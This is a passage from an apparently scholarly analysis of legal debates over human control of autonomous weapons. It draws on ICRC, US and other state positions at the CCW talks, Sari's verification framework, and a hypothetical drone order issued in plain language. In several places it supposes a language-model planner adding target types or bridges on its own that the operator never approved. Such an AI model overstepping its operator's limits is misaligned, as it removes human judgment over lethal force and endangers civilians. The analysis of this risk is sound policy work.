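An approval screen could fix much of this. If the software displays the target types it has derived and the operator strikes out the excavator and the people, then a human has set the profile. But the operator has to understand the list. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group, started from the premise that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. The same premise applies to an operator who approves a list without understanding it.

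The Geneva rule against a weapon "significantly" modifying its own mission parameters seems to address only part of this problem. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS expressly included changes made through real-time machine learning, which would cover a planner that added a third bridge at two in the morning. The rule would probably not cover the excavators, because the model modified nothing when it put them on the list at ten in the evening, while turning the sentence into a plan. It filled in a parameter that the operator had left blank, and a rule against changing the operator's choices is of little use there.

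The word "significantly" weakens the rule further, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil society bulletin on the talks, records some concern about it. By the last session the draft barred modifications "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human". Israel wanted to bar only modifications that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that lawful updates can be made within constraints people set in advance. Under Israel's wording, the model could keep adding target types all night, provided each addition was lawful, and no human would have to check that it was. Türkiye reads the adopted clause as depending on what a human authorised beforehand. This leaves open whether the operator who gave the east-bank order authorised the sentence or the plan. If authorising the sentence is enough, that authorisation covers almost anything the model lists.

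In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for CCW delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) offer a better test than any of these wordings. They wanted every system to have clear goals, subgoals and constraints that its human operators can understand. In the river case, the language model writes the subgoals. Someone applying this test would check whether the operator knew what was in the structured plan, including its polygon and list of classes.

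### Tanks, but no trucks and no people

The ICRC's proposed limit on targets follows from the delay between activation and strike. The user makes the legal assessment at ten in the evening, and the drone strikes at half past three. The user can rely on that assessment only if the target's legal status is unlikely to change in between.

Some objects are military by nature, such as tanks, armoured personnel carriers, military radars, fighter jets and warships. Others become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and they can stop being so at any time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only as long as the army uses it that way. In the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the vehicle is a bus that goes back to carrying civilians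 before the strike. These objects are also harder to distinguish from civilian ones with sensors. A weapon that looks for the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine will seldom hit a merchant ship by mistake, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks carrying soldiers may well hit the same model of truck with a fleeing family inside.

The river order doesn't rule out destroying the bridges, which might take fewer munitions than destroying the tanks. But the ICRC lists a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross as an example of an object that is not military by nature. Destroying it is lawful only if doing so offers a definite military advantage at that time, which depends on what the enemy intends. A model that switched from tanks to bridges for efficiency would still be pursuing exactly the goal it was given, but it would have moved from the safest category of target to a much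 riskier one.

The ICRC claims only that targets of a military nature, such as tanks, carry a lower risk. An attack on a tank can still harm passengers on a bus behind it, so the ICRC would keep its other limits.

The same gap in time underlies the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. A person's legal protection can change within seconds, and often depends on things that a sensor can't measure. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may produce similar sensor readings. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium take it to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it to mean a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for money keeps protection against attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the act lasts, and the two thefts may look identical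 from above. The ICRC adds that swarms of autonomous weapons used against soldiers might leave no survivors if they couldn't recognise the wounded or the surrendering, which the law forbids as denial of quarter.

In its working paper, the ICRC also worries that weapons built to find and kill people might spread to police forces and armed groups. The experts' draft contained neither the ban nor the limit to objects military by nature, so the ICRC proposed wording for both in August 2026. After the Review Conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, again called for the ban.

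### Where "individual attacks" came from

The demand that humans control each attack began with campaigners. Article 36 called in March 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. A year later, its *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a wider proposal for a legal duty to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Other groups and some states took up the phrase. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that humans should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", which is the distinction that matters for goal-level tasking.

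Two papers for the CCW meeting of April 2016, one by Article 36 and one by Roff and Moyes, set out the legal reasoning behind the phrase. Both start from the fact that the law addresses humans. A weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process, not applying the law of war, and a commander must anticipate the results when assessing whether the planned attack is lawful. The Protocol requires people to make that assessment for "an attack", so a human must exercise judgment over each attack. A machine therefore may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgment, and it may not set its own military objective.

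Soldiers distinguish the tactical level of war, where units fight, from the operational and strategic levels, where commanders plan campaigns and whole wars. Roff and Moyes place the duty of human judgment at the tactical level. Orders from higher up don't satisfy it, because a commander who approves a large operation on its broad expected results may be approving many smaller actions that would each be illegal. Their deeper fear was that if weapons can travel further and operate for longer, armies will be tempted to call everything such a weapon does one attack, and the human judgment will become too general to protect anyone. Article 36 added that national weapons reviews can't prevent this, since the weapon would erode the concept of an attack, which reviewers use to test it.

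Both papers accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has defined in practical terms how far apart those objects may be or how long an attack may last. They also infer, without citing the negotiating record, that the Protocol's drafters wanted judgment attack by attack. So the phrase settles less than it seems to. An order covering two bridges for one night might well count as tactical, but an order from a corps headquarters to hold a river line for a month would not.

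Several states used comparable language in the final session, according to the United Nations transcript:

- Norway said that humans must interpret the law, apply it to the facts at hand, and be able to carry the result through to the weapon. It opposed wording that it read as making a determination before activation sufficient, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change.
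- Pakistan objected to the same wording. A state could predict in good faith that a weapon would comply, and so discharge its duty, whatever capacity it had to constrain what the weapon then did.
- Bangladesh wanted more than a general legal assessment. Humans should decide on the basis of the anticipated effects and circumstances "of the attack", and their role must not become merely remote or procedural.
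- Nigeria supported requiring humans to determine from an attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon will be lawful, and wanted to keep a limit on the number of engagements.
- Panama spoke in broader terms, saying that distinction, proportionality and precautions demand a great deal of human control and reasoning.

None of them asked for a human to approve every strike. Norway accepted that a determination before activation can sometimes be enough, and both Norway and Pakistan supported stating explicitly that control need not be constant or direct. Norway suggested capping the number of engagements a weapon may carry out before someone has to authorise it again. With a cap of two, the river operator would have to look again after the second explosion, and could then learn that the first one had hit an ambulance.

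### Weapons already in service

For decades, navies have used guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, without a sailor assessing each one. Few states would accept a rule that outlawed those guns. In Geneva, Singapore raised a version of this objection to a proposal that humans should retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. In air defence, threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully, and Singapore thought the proposal contradicted the notion of autonomy. Norway replied that the wording didn't require constant control, only that a person be able to apply the outcome of a judgment to the weapon at the point where the law requires that judgment.

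The ICRC answers that armed forces typically aim such weapons at missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them under real-time supervision, which the ICRC had already noted in 2021, and either where there are no civilians or behind barriers they put up to keep civilians out. A captain who switches on such a gun can pass the test in step 4, because very little else approaches a warship at the speed of a missile. A British minister also told the House of Commons in June 2013 that a person is always involved in setting the parameters of a defensive system's automatic mode (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

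Mines are the exception, and the ICRC cites them as a warning. It regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons that armies used with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. States have also set numerical limits on weapons that find their own targets. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons that carry fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

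This is a good reply, but it requires conceding that a human can judge an attack adequately through a category, without having any particular missile in mind. The naval gun and the river order then differ in degree, in how cluttered the surroundings are, how long the weapon operates and whether anyone can stop it. The campaigners' slogan suggests a sharper line than a difference in degree. The ICRC's argument does not depend on the slogan, since step 5 is about how many outcomes a person can foresee.

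### Could a better sentence supply the limits?

One objection is that if limits are what matter, the operator can state them in ordinary language. An order can include a maximum number of strikes, a list of permitted targets and an instruction to hold fire near buses. The objection is partly right. In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), Article 36 welcomed limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements as central to meaningful human control, and an operator can state all of these in a sentence.

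An operator can set excellent limits for a place they know nothing about. The instruction "Keep away from the village" restricts where the drones go, but the operator can give it without knowing who will be on the road at half past three. Article 36 wanted users to understand what will trigger force in the concrete circumstances of use, and setting limits doesn't require that understanding.

The operator also has to know what the software will do with the words. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts that March, warned that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave but can't reliably test more complex ones. A planner built on a language model is one of the more complex ones. If "hold fire near buses" produces a 100-metre margin on one night and a 30-metre margin on another, the operator hasn't set a limit that anyone could rely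 on. A fixed menu of values would help, though it would lose some of the convenience of speech.

The ICRC bases its own answer on the rules on precautions. Advance instructions are not enough by themselves, because the duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack continues after they are given. The choice of weapon is also a precaution. If the army could feasibly have used a drone that sends a picture and waits for an answer, and this would have reduced the danger to civilians, the law may require that drone, however well the order to the other one was worded. The ICRC says "may" because feasibility depends on the circumstances. Jamming at the river, for example, could make waiting for an answer impossible.

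The strict view therefore leaves room for some goal-level orders. Applied to a few examples, the ICRC's argument and its proposed limits give roughly these results:

| Order | What the operator has fixed | Acceptable on the strict view? |
|---|---|---|
| "Destroy the tank in this picture" | One particular target | Yes, under the ordinary rules; homing in on a pre-defined target doesn't make a weapon autonomous in the ICRC's sense |
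| "Hit up to three tanks on the closed road in the next twenty minutes; hold fire if the link drops" | Target type, number, place and time | Yes, if the operator knows that no civilians are there and can call the drones off |
| The river order | Target type, area and deadline, with margins and classes left to software | Not as it stands, because of the village, the six hours and the unreliable link |
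| "Stop the trucks that supply the far bank" | Objects that may be military only through their use | No |
| "Keep the enemy from using the east bank" | An aim | No, unless a human first sets the target types and the other limits |
| "Let nobody cross" | People as targets | No, whatever the other limits |

The hard cases lie between the second order and the third. The ICRC gives no figures, so a commander deciding whether two hours and three square kilometres would be acceptable has to judge from what is likely to be on the road that night.

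## The case that stated intent and limits are enough

On the permissive view, a commander who works out what is likely to be on the road that night and sets the drones' limits accordingly has already made the judgment the law requires. People exercise judgment when they plan the operation, choose the weapon, and decide where and for how long it may work. If they do that properly, nobody needs to look at each tank before a drone hits it.

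### Weapons that do what the commander wants

The United States has defended this position in Geneva for most of a decade. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, states that the key issue is making sure that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The danger is an "unintended engagement", which the Pentagon defines as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A commander who wants to fight lawfully can do so with a weapon that reliably does what the commander wants, but may kill civilians with an unreliable one, however closely someone supervises it.

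The argument separates judgment from control. The Americans wrote that an operator can control every function of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button to approve each strike a computer recommends. Giving up control can also serve a person's intentions. Their example is a US Air Force system that takes control from the pilot when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, keeps it from crashing, as the pilot wants, and returns control once the danger has passed.

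The war in Gaza gave an example of people pressing an approval button by reflex. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani's *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that Israeli operators often spent only twenty seconds on each person proposed as a target by a system called Lavender. The article counts this against the American position, because a flexible standard of "appropriate" judgment can shrink to a formality when machines produce targets faster than people can consider them. That is fair, but the operators in Gaza did have each target in front of them. At the same pace, somebody approving eight pictures at the river would finish in two minutes and forty seconds. An operator who spent an hour before launch finding out who uses the eastern bridge at night would probably have exercised more judgment. This is the permissive side's best argument, and it is strong against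 anyone who thinks an approval screen is enough, but weaker against the ICRC, which doesn't ask for one.

The United States also denies that the weapon itself must be able to tell a military objective from a civilian object. People can make that distinction beforehand by confining the weapon to an area that is a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, or by having it search for a signal that civilians don't emit, such as the frequency of a military radar.

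According to the 2018 paper, though, even an attack on an authorised target may be unintended if the facts change significantly between the authorisation and the strike, for example because the two sides agree a ceasefire. Pentagon policy therefore requires weapons to finish within the time the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. A ceasefire at midnight would make the strike at half past three unintended. If jamming might keep the news from reaching the drones, the operator has to allow for that at ten in the evening, probably by ordering a shorter mission.

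### Aiming at whatever turns up

Two years later, the United States addressed a situation very close to the river operator's. Its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposed that forces may lawfully use a weapon that selects its own targets even where the operator "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group of targets", subject to conditions under each of the attacker's main duties.

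An operator can comply with distinction in two ways. The first is to use the weapon in an area that is itself a military objective. The second is to intend an attack on whatever military objectives appear, using a weapon that identifies them with sufficient reliability. The United States gives the example of an active protection system, which shoots down approaching projectiles. The operator at the river would have to rely on the second way, because 12 square kilometres with a village nearby are almost certainly not a military objective. The United States gives no figure for "sufficient". If one strike in fifty hits something that only looks like an enemy armoured vehicle, the chance of at least one such mistake over eight independent strikes is about 15 per cent. That risk might be tolerable if the lookalikes are wrecks, but much less so if they are ambulances.

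For proportionality, the commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm using all the relevant information available. The United States lists what this includes:

- which civilians and civilian objects are in the area during the mission
- how well the weapon selects and strikes military objectives
- the danger to civilians when it hits a lawful target
- how many lawful targets it is likely to meet
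- how well any precautions work

Precautions may include warnings, monitoring the weapon, and mechanisms that make it destroy or deactivate itself.

So an operator who states a goal without knowing any of these things doesn't meet the American conditions. The ICRC would ask much the same questions about the road, the village and the sensors, but it wants the answers to let the user conclude that every reasonably foreseeable strike would be lawful. The United States wants a reliable weapon and expected harm that is not excessive compared with the expected advantage, which many states measure over an attack as a whole. The United States adds that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions is not in itself a violation, and that lawyers must judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew at the time. If a drone hits an ambulance after a careful and reasonable forecast, the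 operator may have done nothing unlawful, as is true today of a gunner whose shell falls short.

### Which governments agree

In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a September statement to the experts, the United States said that humanitarian law "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such". According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates said in March 2025 and March 2026 that existing law does not require the proposed standards of human control, and that such standards could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. At the March 2026 session they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that many delegations thought the new phrase too weak to protect civilians.

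Pakistan described the weakness in September, in a session transcribed by the United Nations. It said that care is a standard of conduct, which is different from the capacity to act.

By then the American position had become slightly more accommodating. On the morning of 1 September, according to the United Nations (2026), the US delegate accepted that people must judge in good faith what the law requires and must put that judgment into effect, directly or indirectly, including through measures taken before use. But the delegate said that control and judgment should not become legal standards, and that armed forces have for decades built automated controls into weapons that have "given effect to human judgments". The United States also objected to making indirect control conditional on a specific finding that the use would be lawful, because it believed that existing law does not require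 such a finding and that making one is not always practically possible.

Türkiye told the same meeting that a rule of customary law needs consistent state practice and a belief among states that the practice is obligatory, and that human control over force has not reached that point. It fully agreed that human control has practical value as policy. In its statement of 4 September, it similarly said that references to control and human judgment create no new standard. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye added that nobody should read these references as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that authorised parameters leave room for autonomous functions, "including for self-protection and navigation".

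Few people would object to those two examples, a drone dodging a missile or flying round a jammer. Adding a third bridge or a new type of target would be a much bigger step, and the word "including" doesn't rule it out. Türkiye's remarks on 1 September suggest that it wants broad latitude. It proposed that a human could authorise either a modification or the later use of the modified system, so that weapons could complete their missions under jamming. But with the radio link down, the operator could hardly authorise either one except in general terms before launch.

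Israel says most clearly that human judgment can come early. Its delegate said in the afternoon session that people can exercise it through the system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. Israel wanted the experts' text to require a lawful outcome and to leave out the decision-making process behind it. That goes further than the American position, which requires people to make certain judgments.

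Czechia, whose position lies between the extremes of the debate, gave the version of this argument most useful for goal-level tasking. It said that people can exercise judgment during legal review, testing and preparation, not only just before each engagement, by fixing the weapon's purpose, target profile, limits and conditions for activation and termination. But it did not accept "the transfer of legal judgment to another autonomous system". Software may classify objects using criteria that people have set, but people must decide when a category of targets may be attacked. On that view, the operator may let a drone recognise a tank but may not let a language model decide that excavators may be attacked.

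Russia, which would leave the methods of control to each state, objected to making a forecast of the weapon's effects mandatory, partly because it was unclear who would decide whether the forecast had been correct. The American conditions rest largely on such forecasts, so the two governments can oppose the same clause for incompatible reasons. India accepted that compliance needs control and human judgment, but it had reservations about the list of measures, which it saw as aids that states might apply selectively. It also pointed out that operators can't always deactivate a weapon in time. It did not argue that an operator's stated intent is enough.

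The opposing states' arguments were just as varied. On 31 August, in a session transcribed by the United Nations (2026), Bangladesh said that "Human control should not end with defining a category of targets" and should extend to determining the specific ones, a requirement the river order does not meet. Ireland objected that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less the operator's original assessment is worth. It wanted to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely". An American lawyer could agree with much of that, given the example of the ceasefire. The adopted text moved partway towards the permissive states' position. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it, including by narrowing its legal scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law and by cutting the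 reference to ethical considerations.

### The wider loop

People debating autonomous weapons usually describe human control as a loop around the moment of firing. A person "in the loop" approves each strike, and a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), by two Dutch advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), describes a larger loop that extends beyond the moment of firing.

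Their working definition, which the Dutch government repeated in its reply, covers a weapon that selects and attacks targets with pre-programmed characteristics after people have decided to deploy it, and that no one can then stop. People still play a large part in its use, because they program the characteristics and decide on the deployment. According to the Dutch government, people in this "wider loop" also weigh the choice of target, the choice of weapon and the plan of attack, including possible collateral damage, before deployment, and they assess the effects afterwards.

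Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, made a related argument in 2019 based on ordinary air operations. People already exercise judgment when planning, approving and carrying out attacks, and the pilot may never see the target. For example, analysts find a bunker, planners choose a bomb and estimate who could be hurt, a commander approves the attack, and a pilot drops the bomb through cloud onto a set of coordinates. A rule requiring whoever releases a weapon to see its target would outlaw much modern bombing, including some of the most carefully planned attacks.

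This argument defeats a crude version of the strict view, but it gives less support to the river order. The pilot can rely on the analysts, the planners and the commander because between them they considered that particular bunker and the people around it, whereas nobody has considered any particular tank at the river. The Dutch bodies evidently meant their argument to cover such cases too, since their definition refers to characteristics and not to individual targets, but the bombing raid example doesn't support that extension.

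The value of the wider loop also depends on the work people do in it. An air staff may spend days on one bunker. Conversational tasking is attractive because a single operator can launch a mission with a sentence while software does much of what the staff used to do. If the software also chooses the target types and estimates the collateral damage, people have largely left the wider loop as well as the narrow one. The permissive argument is far stronger for an army that keeps its planners and lawyers and uses the language interface only to pass on their decisions.

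In the Dutch parliament, the green party GroenLinks objected that control in the wider loop was too little and said the government should insist on at least a person on the loop. The government responded by distinguishing autonomous weapons, which remain under meaningful human control if forces use them responsibly, from "fully autonomous" ones, which do not and which it rejected in advance. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the advisory bodies AIV and CAVV still considered human control essential for complying with the law. They urged the Netherlands to speak out for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

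### Lieutenants and missiles

Soldiers have a more familiar model for orders of this kind in mission command, in which commanders state their intent and leave the rest to subordinates. Corbett notes in his Modern War Institute article that both Ukrainian and Western forces have found that rigid orders cause unnecessary deaths.

A captain might tell a lieutenant to keep enemy armour off two bridges until dawn. The lieutenant places an anti-tank team on each approach, and a gunner fires at a tank while the captain is asleep. The captain never learns which tank it was. Few people would say that the captain failed to exercise judgment or that the attack lacked it. An operator might reasonably ask why the same order is inadequate when given to drones.

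The usual reply is that the lieutenant and the gunner are people. The gunner sees the crew climbing out with their hands up and doesn't fire. The lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can try either of them for what they did. The captain can leave so much unsaid because each person further down will make their own judgment under the same law. The United States concedes that machines are different. It wrote in 2018 that they are "not intervening moral agents", by which it meant that people can't escape responsibility by blaming the weapon. But if no other moral agent stands between the operator and the tank, nobody will make the gunner's judgment at half past three, so the operator must make as much of it as possible beforehand, at ten in the evening.

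Defenders of the permissive view answer that armies already use weapons without a person deciding on each specific target. In its paper, the United States cites the HARM missile, which homes in on enemy radars, and the SMArt 155, an anti-tank artillery shell. Both detect categories of target that people have programmed into them and steer themselves to a match. The United States argues that this does not delegate decisions to a machine, because the programming and sensors carry out the intentions of the forces that fire the weapon. A drone may even have an advantage over a shell. Finland told the experts that with every weapon, people can no longer abort an attack after a certain point, but the software on board an autonomous weapon can still call it off.

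This counter-reply shows that the law doesn't always require a second human judgment after launch, but it works for those weapons because the intention behind them is narrow. "Hit a radar that is transmitting" fits almost entirely into the missile's programming, which leaves little to interpret. Officers give lieutenants broad intentions because they can't write down everything that might matter. Neither precedent does much to support giving a broad order to a machine, since mission command concerns broad orders to people and guided missiles carry out narrow ones. The river order is somewhere between the lieutenant's order and the missile's, and it gets closer to the missile's with each limit that people set themselves rather than leave to the machine.

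### What ordinary language could add

Conversational tasking might narrow this gap. A form with fixed fields can record a target type, an area, a deadline and a maximum number of strikes, but speech can convey more. The operator could say, "We need their armour off this bank until our engineers finish at dawn. If the column turns back, let it go. Medics have been using the eastern bridge, so be careful there, and hit the bridge-layers before the tanks." That order contains a purpose, an exception, a warning and a priority, and few designers would have thought to include a field for each. If the drones act on all of it, they will carry out the operator's intention much better than drones given only "armoured vehicle" and a polygon.

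There is little evidence yet that they would. Corbett wrote that research had shown software can extract the meaning of written intent and break it into tasks, but that little research beyond this basic work concerned military use. He also conceded that some key tasks don't translate easily into discrete steps for a machine. On the ethics of force, he recommended "specific, close-ended tasks" as a way to keep humans part of the process, which is closer to the form with fixed fields than to the speech about the engineers.

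The extra words help only if they affect the part of the system that decides whether to strike. "If the column turns back, let it go" works only if the drones can detect a retreat and hold fire in response. "Be careful there" is harder to implement. A lieutenant would take it to mean looking twice, getting closer and holding fire when in doubt. Software has to convert it into a specific setting, such as a higher confidence threshold near the eastern bridge, or ignore it. An operator who mentions the medics and receives an acknowledgment may believe the medics are safe when the drones' targeting has not changed. A form with fixed fields would then have been better, because the operator could have seen that it had no field for medics. The software must also behave consistently from one night to the next, which only testing can establish.

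A stated purpose can justify either stopping an attack or expanding it. If the engineers finish early, the purpose gives the drone's software grounds to stop. But it could also justify destroying a ferry that the operator never mentioned, since that too would keep armour off the bank. Officers want both kinds of initiative from a human subordinate, but designers could allow a weapon's software to use the purpose only to hold fire, and require a person to approve anything that adds a target, a place or more time. That would reduce military flexibility somewhat, especially under jamming, but would keep much of the benefit that conversation could offer civilians.

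Someone must also be able to compare the strikes with the stated intent afterwards. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate on 4 June 2026 and that has not become law, would require the Pentagon to keep records of target selection and operators' actions. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of systems that selected targets "inconsistent with commander intent or rules of engagement", even if no strike followed. A saved conversation would be good evidence for such a review, and probably better than a ticked box. An investigator could use it to check whether the drones had attacked the bridge-layers first and let a retreating column go.

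## The case that operator and machine can share the judgment

The strict and permissive views both tend to treat activation as the deadline for human judgment. The ICRC wants the operator to have assessed every foreseeable strike by then, while the United States thinks careful planning and well-chosen limits can be enough. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can complete the judgment by then if the weapon finds its own targets. In his view, people do part of the work before launch and the weapon does the rest, which is lawful if the weapon does this well enough.

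### Four parts of one duty

Article 57 reads as though verification were a single act, but Sari finds four parts in it:

1. gathering information about a possible target and its surroundings
2. assessing how reliable that information is
3. characterising the object in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective that the attacker may strike
4. confirming that the object the weapon is about to strike is the one the earlier work was about, which he calls individuation

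In a planned raid on a bunker, the first three parts concern a file, and the board that validates the bunker as a lawful target may finish weeks before the raid. NATO doctrine therefore also requires the crew to positively identify the target just before attacking, which is the only check that connects the file to something on the ground.

Most of Sari's argument rests on his reading that the duty attaches to a particular person or object, which he bases on the phrase "the objectives to be attacked" in Article 57. His shorter version, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), gives the example of an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives but does not know whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

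Sari also cites the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. After the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, its judges looked for credible intelligence identifying specific military targets there and found none. In a later case, appeals judges refused to infer from the character of the zones attacked that the attacks were lawful. Neither case involved a weapon that searches for its own targets, so they apply to the river only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, because "there is enemy armour somewhere in these 12 square kilometres" is also a statement about a zone.

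The operator at the river can complete the legal characterisation at ten in the evening, because an enemy tank is a military objective. The operator can also do much of the gathering and assessing, for instance by finding out who uses the road and how well the drones' cameras work in the dark. But the final confirmation has to wait until a drone has found a possible target.

### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

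Sari illustrates this division of labour with two Israeli weapons. The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, is a drone that destroys radars by diving into them, and a crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It flies to a preset area, circles there and searches for radar signals. When it detects a signal, it compares it with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on the radar if the signal matches. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

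People decided beforehand that an active hostile radar is a lawful target, compiled the library, and set how close a match must be. The weapon senses the signals, measures the match, and selects which emitter to hit. It therefore contributes to three of the four parts, yet Sari considers its share modest. The emission it detects is the feature that defines the target category, so little is left to judge. It also strikes as soon as it has a confirmed match, so it doesn't have to keep track of a target's identity over time.

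Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and software that learns before the strike what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the operator chooses the type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael lets each user set the policy on whether a bomb that can't find its target may hit another, and has mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. Because a person normally picks the target, Sari imagines a more autonomous version for his comparison. It would search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns in unknown positions, rank what it finds, divide its attack among the matches and track each one until impact.

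People still make the legal characterisation, since they chose both categories, but the bomb does more than the Harpy. It relies on learned features, such as a hull outline or a long barrel, as proxies for the legally relevant facts, and a tracked crane might share some of these features. Because time passes between detection and impact, it must also confirm that it is still following the same vehicle. Sari raises the possibility that the software could keep adjusting its criteria for a self-propelled gun by itself, which would begin to redefine a category that people had approved, but does not claim that the bomb does this.

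A swarm spreads the work further. Sari pointed out in EJIL: Talk! that in a networked system one node may detect a target, another validate it and a third attack it, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. At the river, one drone could classify a tank at 3.28 and another could strike at 3.31. If the first drone passes on the track badly, the second may hit the ambulance that has pulled up behind the tank.

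### When the machine also picks the category

In both of Sari's examples, people choose the category. He also considers a weapon that runs the whole process, including legal validation, but calls it unrealistic for now. A drone lacks the computing power and network access of a headquarters, and even headquarters automate only separate tasks. He is similarly cautious about the Turkish Kargu-2, which a UN panel described as having a "fire, forget and find" capability in Libya in 2020. Even if the panel was right, its account doesn't show that the drone did a targeting staff's work on board.

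That is convincing for a lone drone, but a system that takes orders in ordinary language can do its planning elsewhere. A model at the command post can turn "Keep the enemy from using the east bank" into a list of target types before anything takes off. It has then taken over the one part of verification that people complete in both of Sari's examples. The full targeting process still hasn't been run, since nobody has tested the intelligence or consulted a lawyer.

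| Part of verification | Harpy | Freer SPICE-250 | River order | East-bank order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People choose the area; the weapon searches it | People choose the area; the weapon searches it | The operator can study the road; the drones watch it | The operator can study the bank; the drones watch it |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required match; the weapon measures it | People set the required match; the weapon measures it | Engineers or the model set the required match; the drones measure it | Engineers or the model set the required match; the drones measure it |
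| Characterising in law | People, through the signature library | People, through the target categories | The operator names a category; the model picks the classes within it | The model, unless a person approves its list |
| Confirming the object | The weapon | The weapon | The drones | The drones |

The river order already leaves some of the legal work to the model. If the model counts armoured ambulances as "armoured vehicles", it makes a legal mistake in a step that looks like translation.

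In principle, Sari's argument would allow even the east-bank order. He concludes that nothing in Article 57 prevents an army from delegating all four parts, provided the system can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But he adds that, other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible requires people to do a verification task themselves when they can feasibly do it more reliably than the machine.

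That condition applies more strongly to language-tasked systems than to Sari's own examples. The usual reason for leaving people out is that they are too slow, but before launch there is plenty of time to read a list of target types. On Sari's reasoning, the operator who gave the east-bank order should normally have to check the list and cross out the excavators. If the model were to add a target type while the radio link was down, Sari's view might permit it, but Czechia's would not.

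In the Lieber Institute article, Sari says that an army may assign a verification task to a system only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and can account for the result afterwards. He drew this condition from a provision on predictable and traceable systems that the negotiators later removed, so the agreed text now supports it less than when he wrote, but it is still sensible. The Harpy seems to meet it, but a planner that lists excavators one night and omits them the next does not.

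### Three objections to the ICRC

Sari mainly disputes the ICRC's claim that people cannot delegate legal determinations to machines. One of Sari's objections is that the ICRC can't separate the technical tasks it would leave to machines from the legal ones it reserves for people. A drone that senses a shape and matches it to a profile with a set level of confidence is gathering information and assessing its reliability. Article 57 requires both, so on this view the machine is carrying out part of the legal duty.

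The ICRC can fairly reply that it already requires a person to judge whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack. Sensing and matching can then be technical tasks, like a blood test. The laboratory runs the test, but a doctor has to know how far to trust a positive result in a particular patient.

Some invented figures show how much that human decision involves. Suppose the drones flag 95 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles and wrongly flag 2 per cent of civilian ones. On a closed road with ten enemy vehicles and a single tractor, a flagged object is almost certainly hostile. On an open road with ten enemy vehicles and 200 civilian ones, the same software would flag on average 9.5 enemy vehicles and four civilian ones, so only about 70 per cent of flagged objects would be hostile.

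Whether 70 per cent is enough depends on a legal standard that states haven't agreed on. According to Sari, Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain demand reasonable certainty. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even when doubt is slight. Sari thinks there should be no single fixed threshold, because the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Either way, a person can choose a standard and find out about the traffic before launch, so the ICRC's reply works well for the Harpy. It is weaker for learned recognition, because people may not know which features the software relies on, and its test results may not carry over to a wet road at night.

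Sari's second objection is that the ICRC overlooks the individual object. The operator can't classify an object at activation, because there is nothing yet to classify. If people must make every legal determination before activation, but this one can only be made afterwards, no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully. A few lawyers accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

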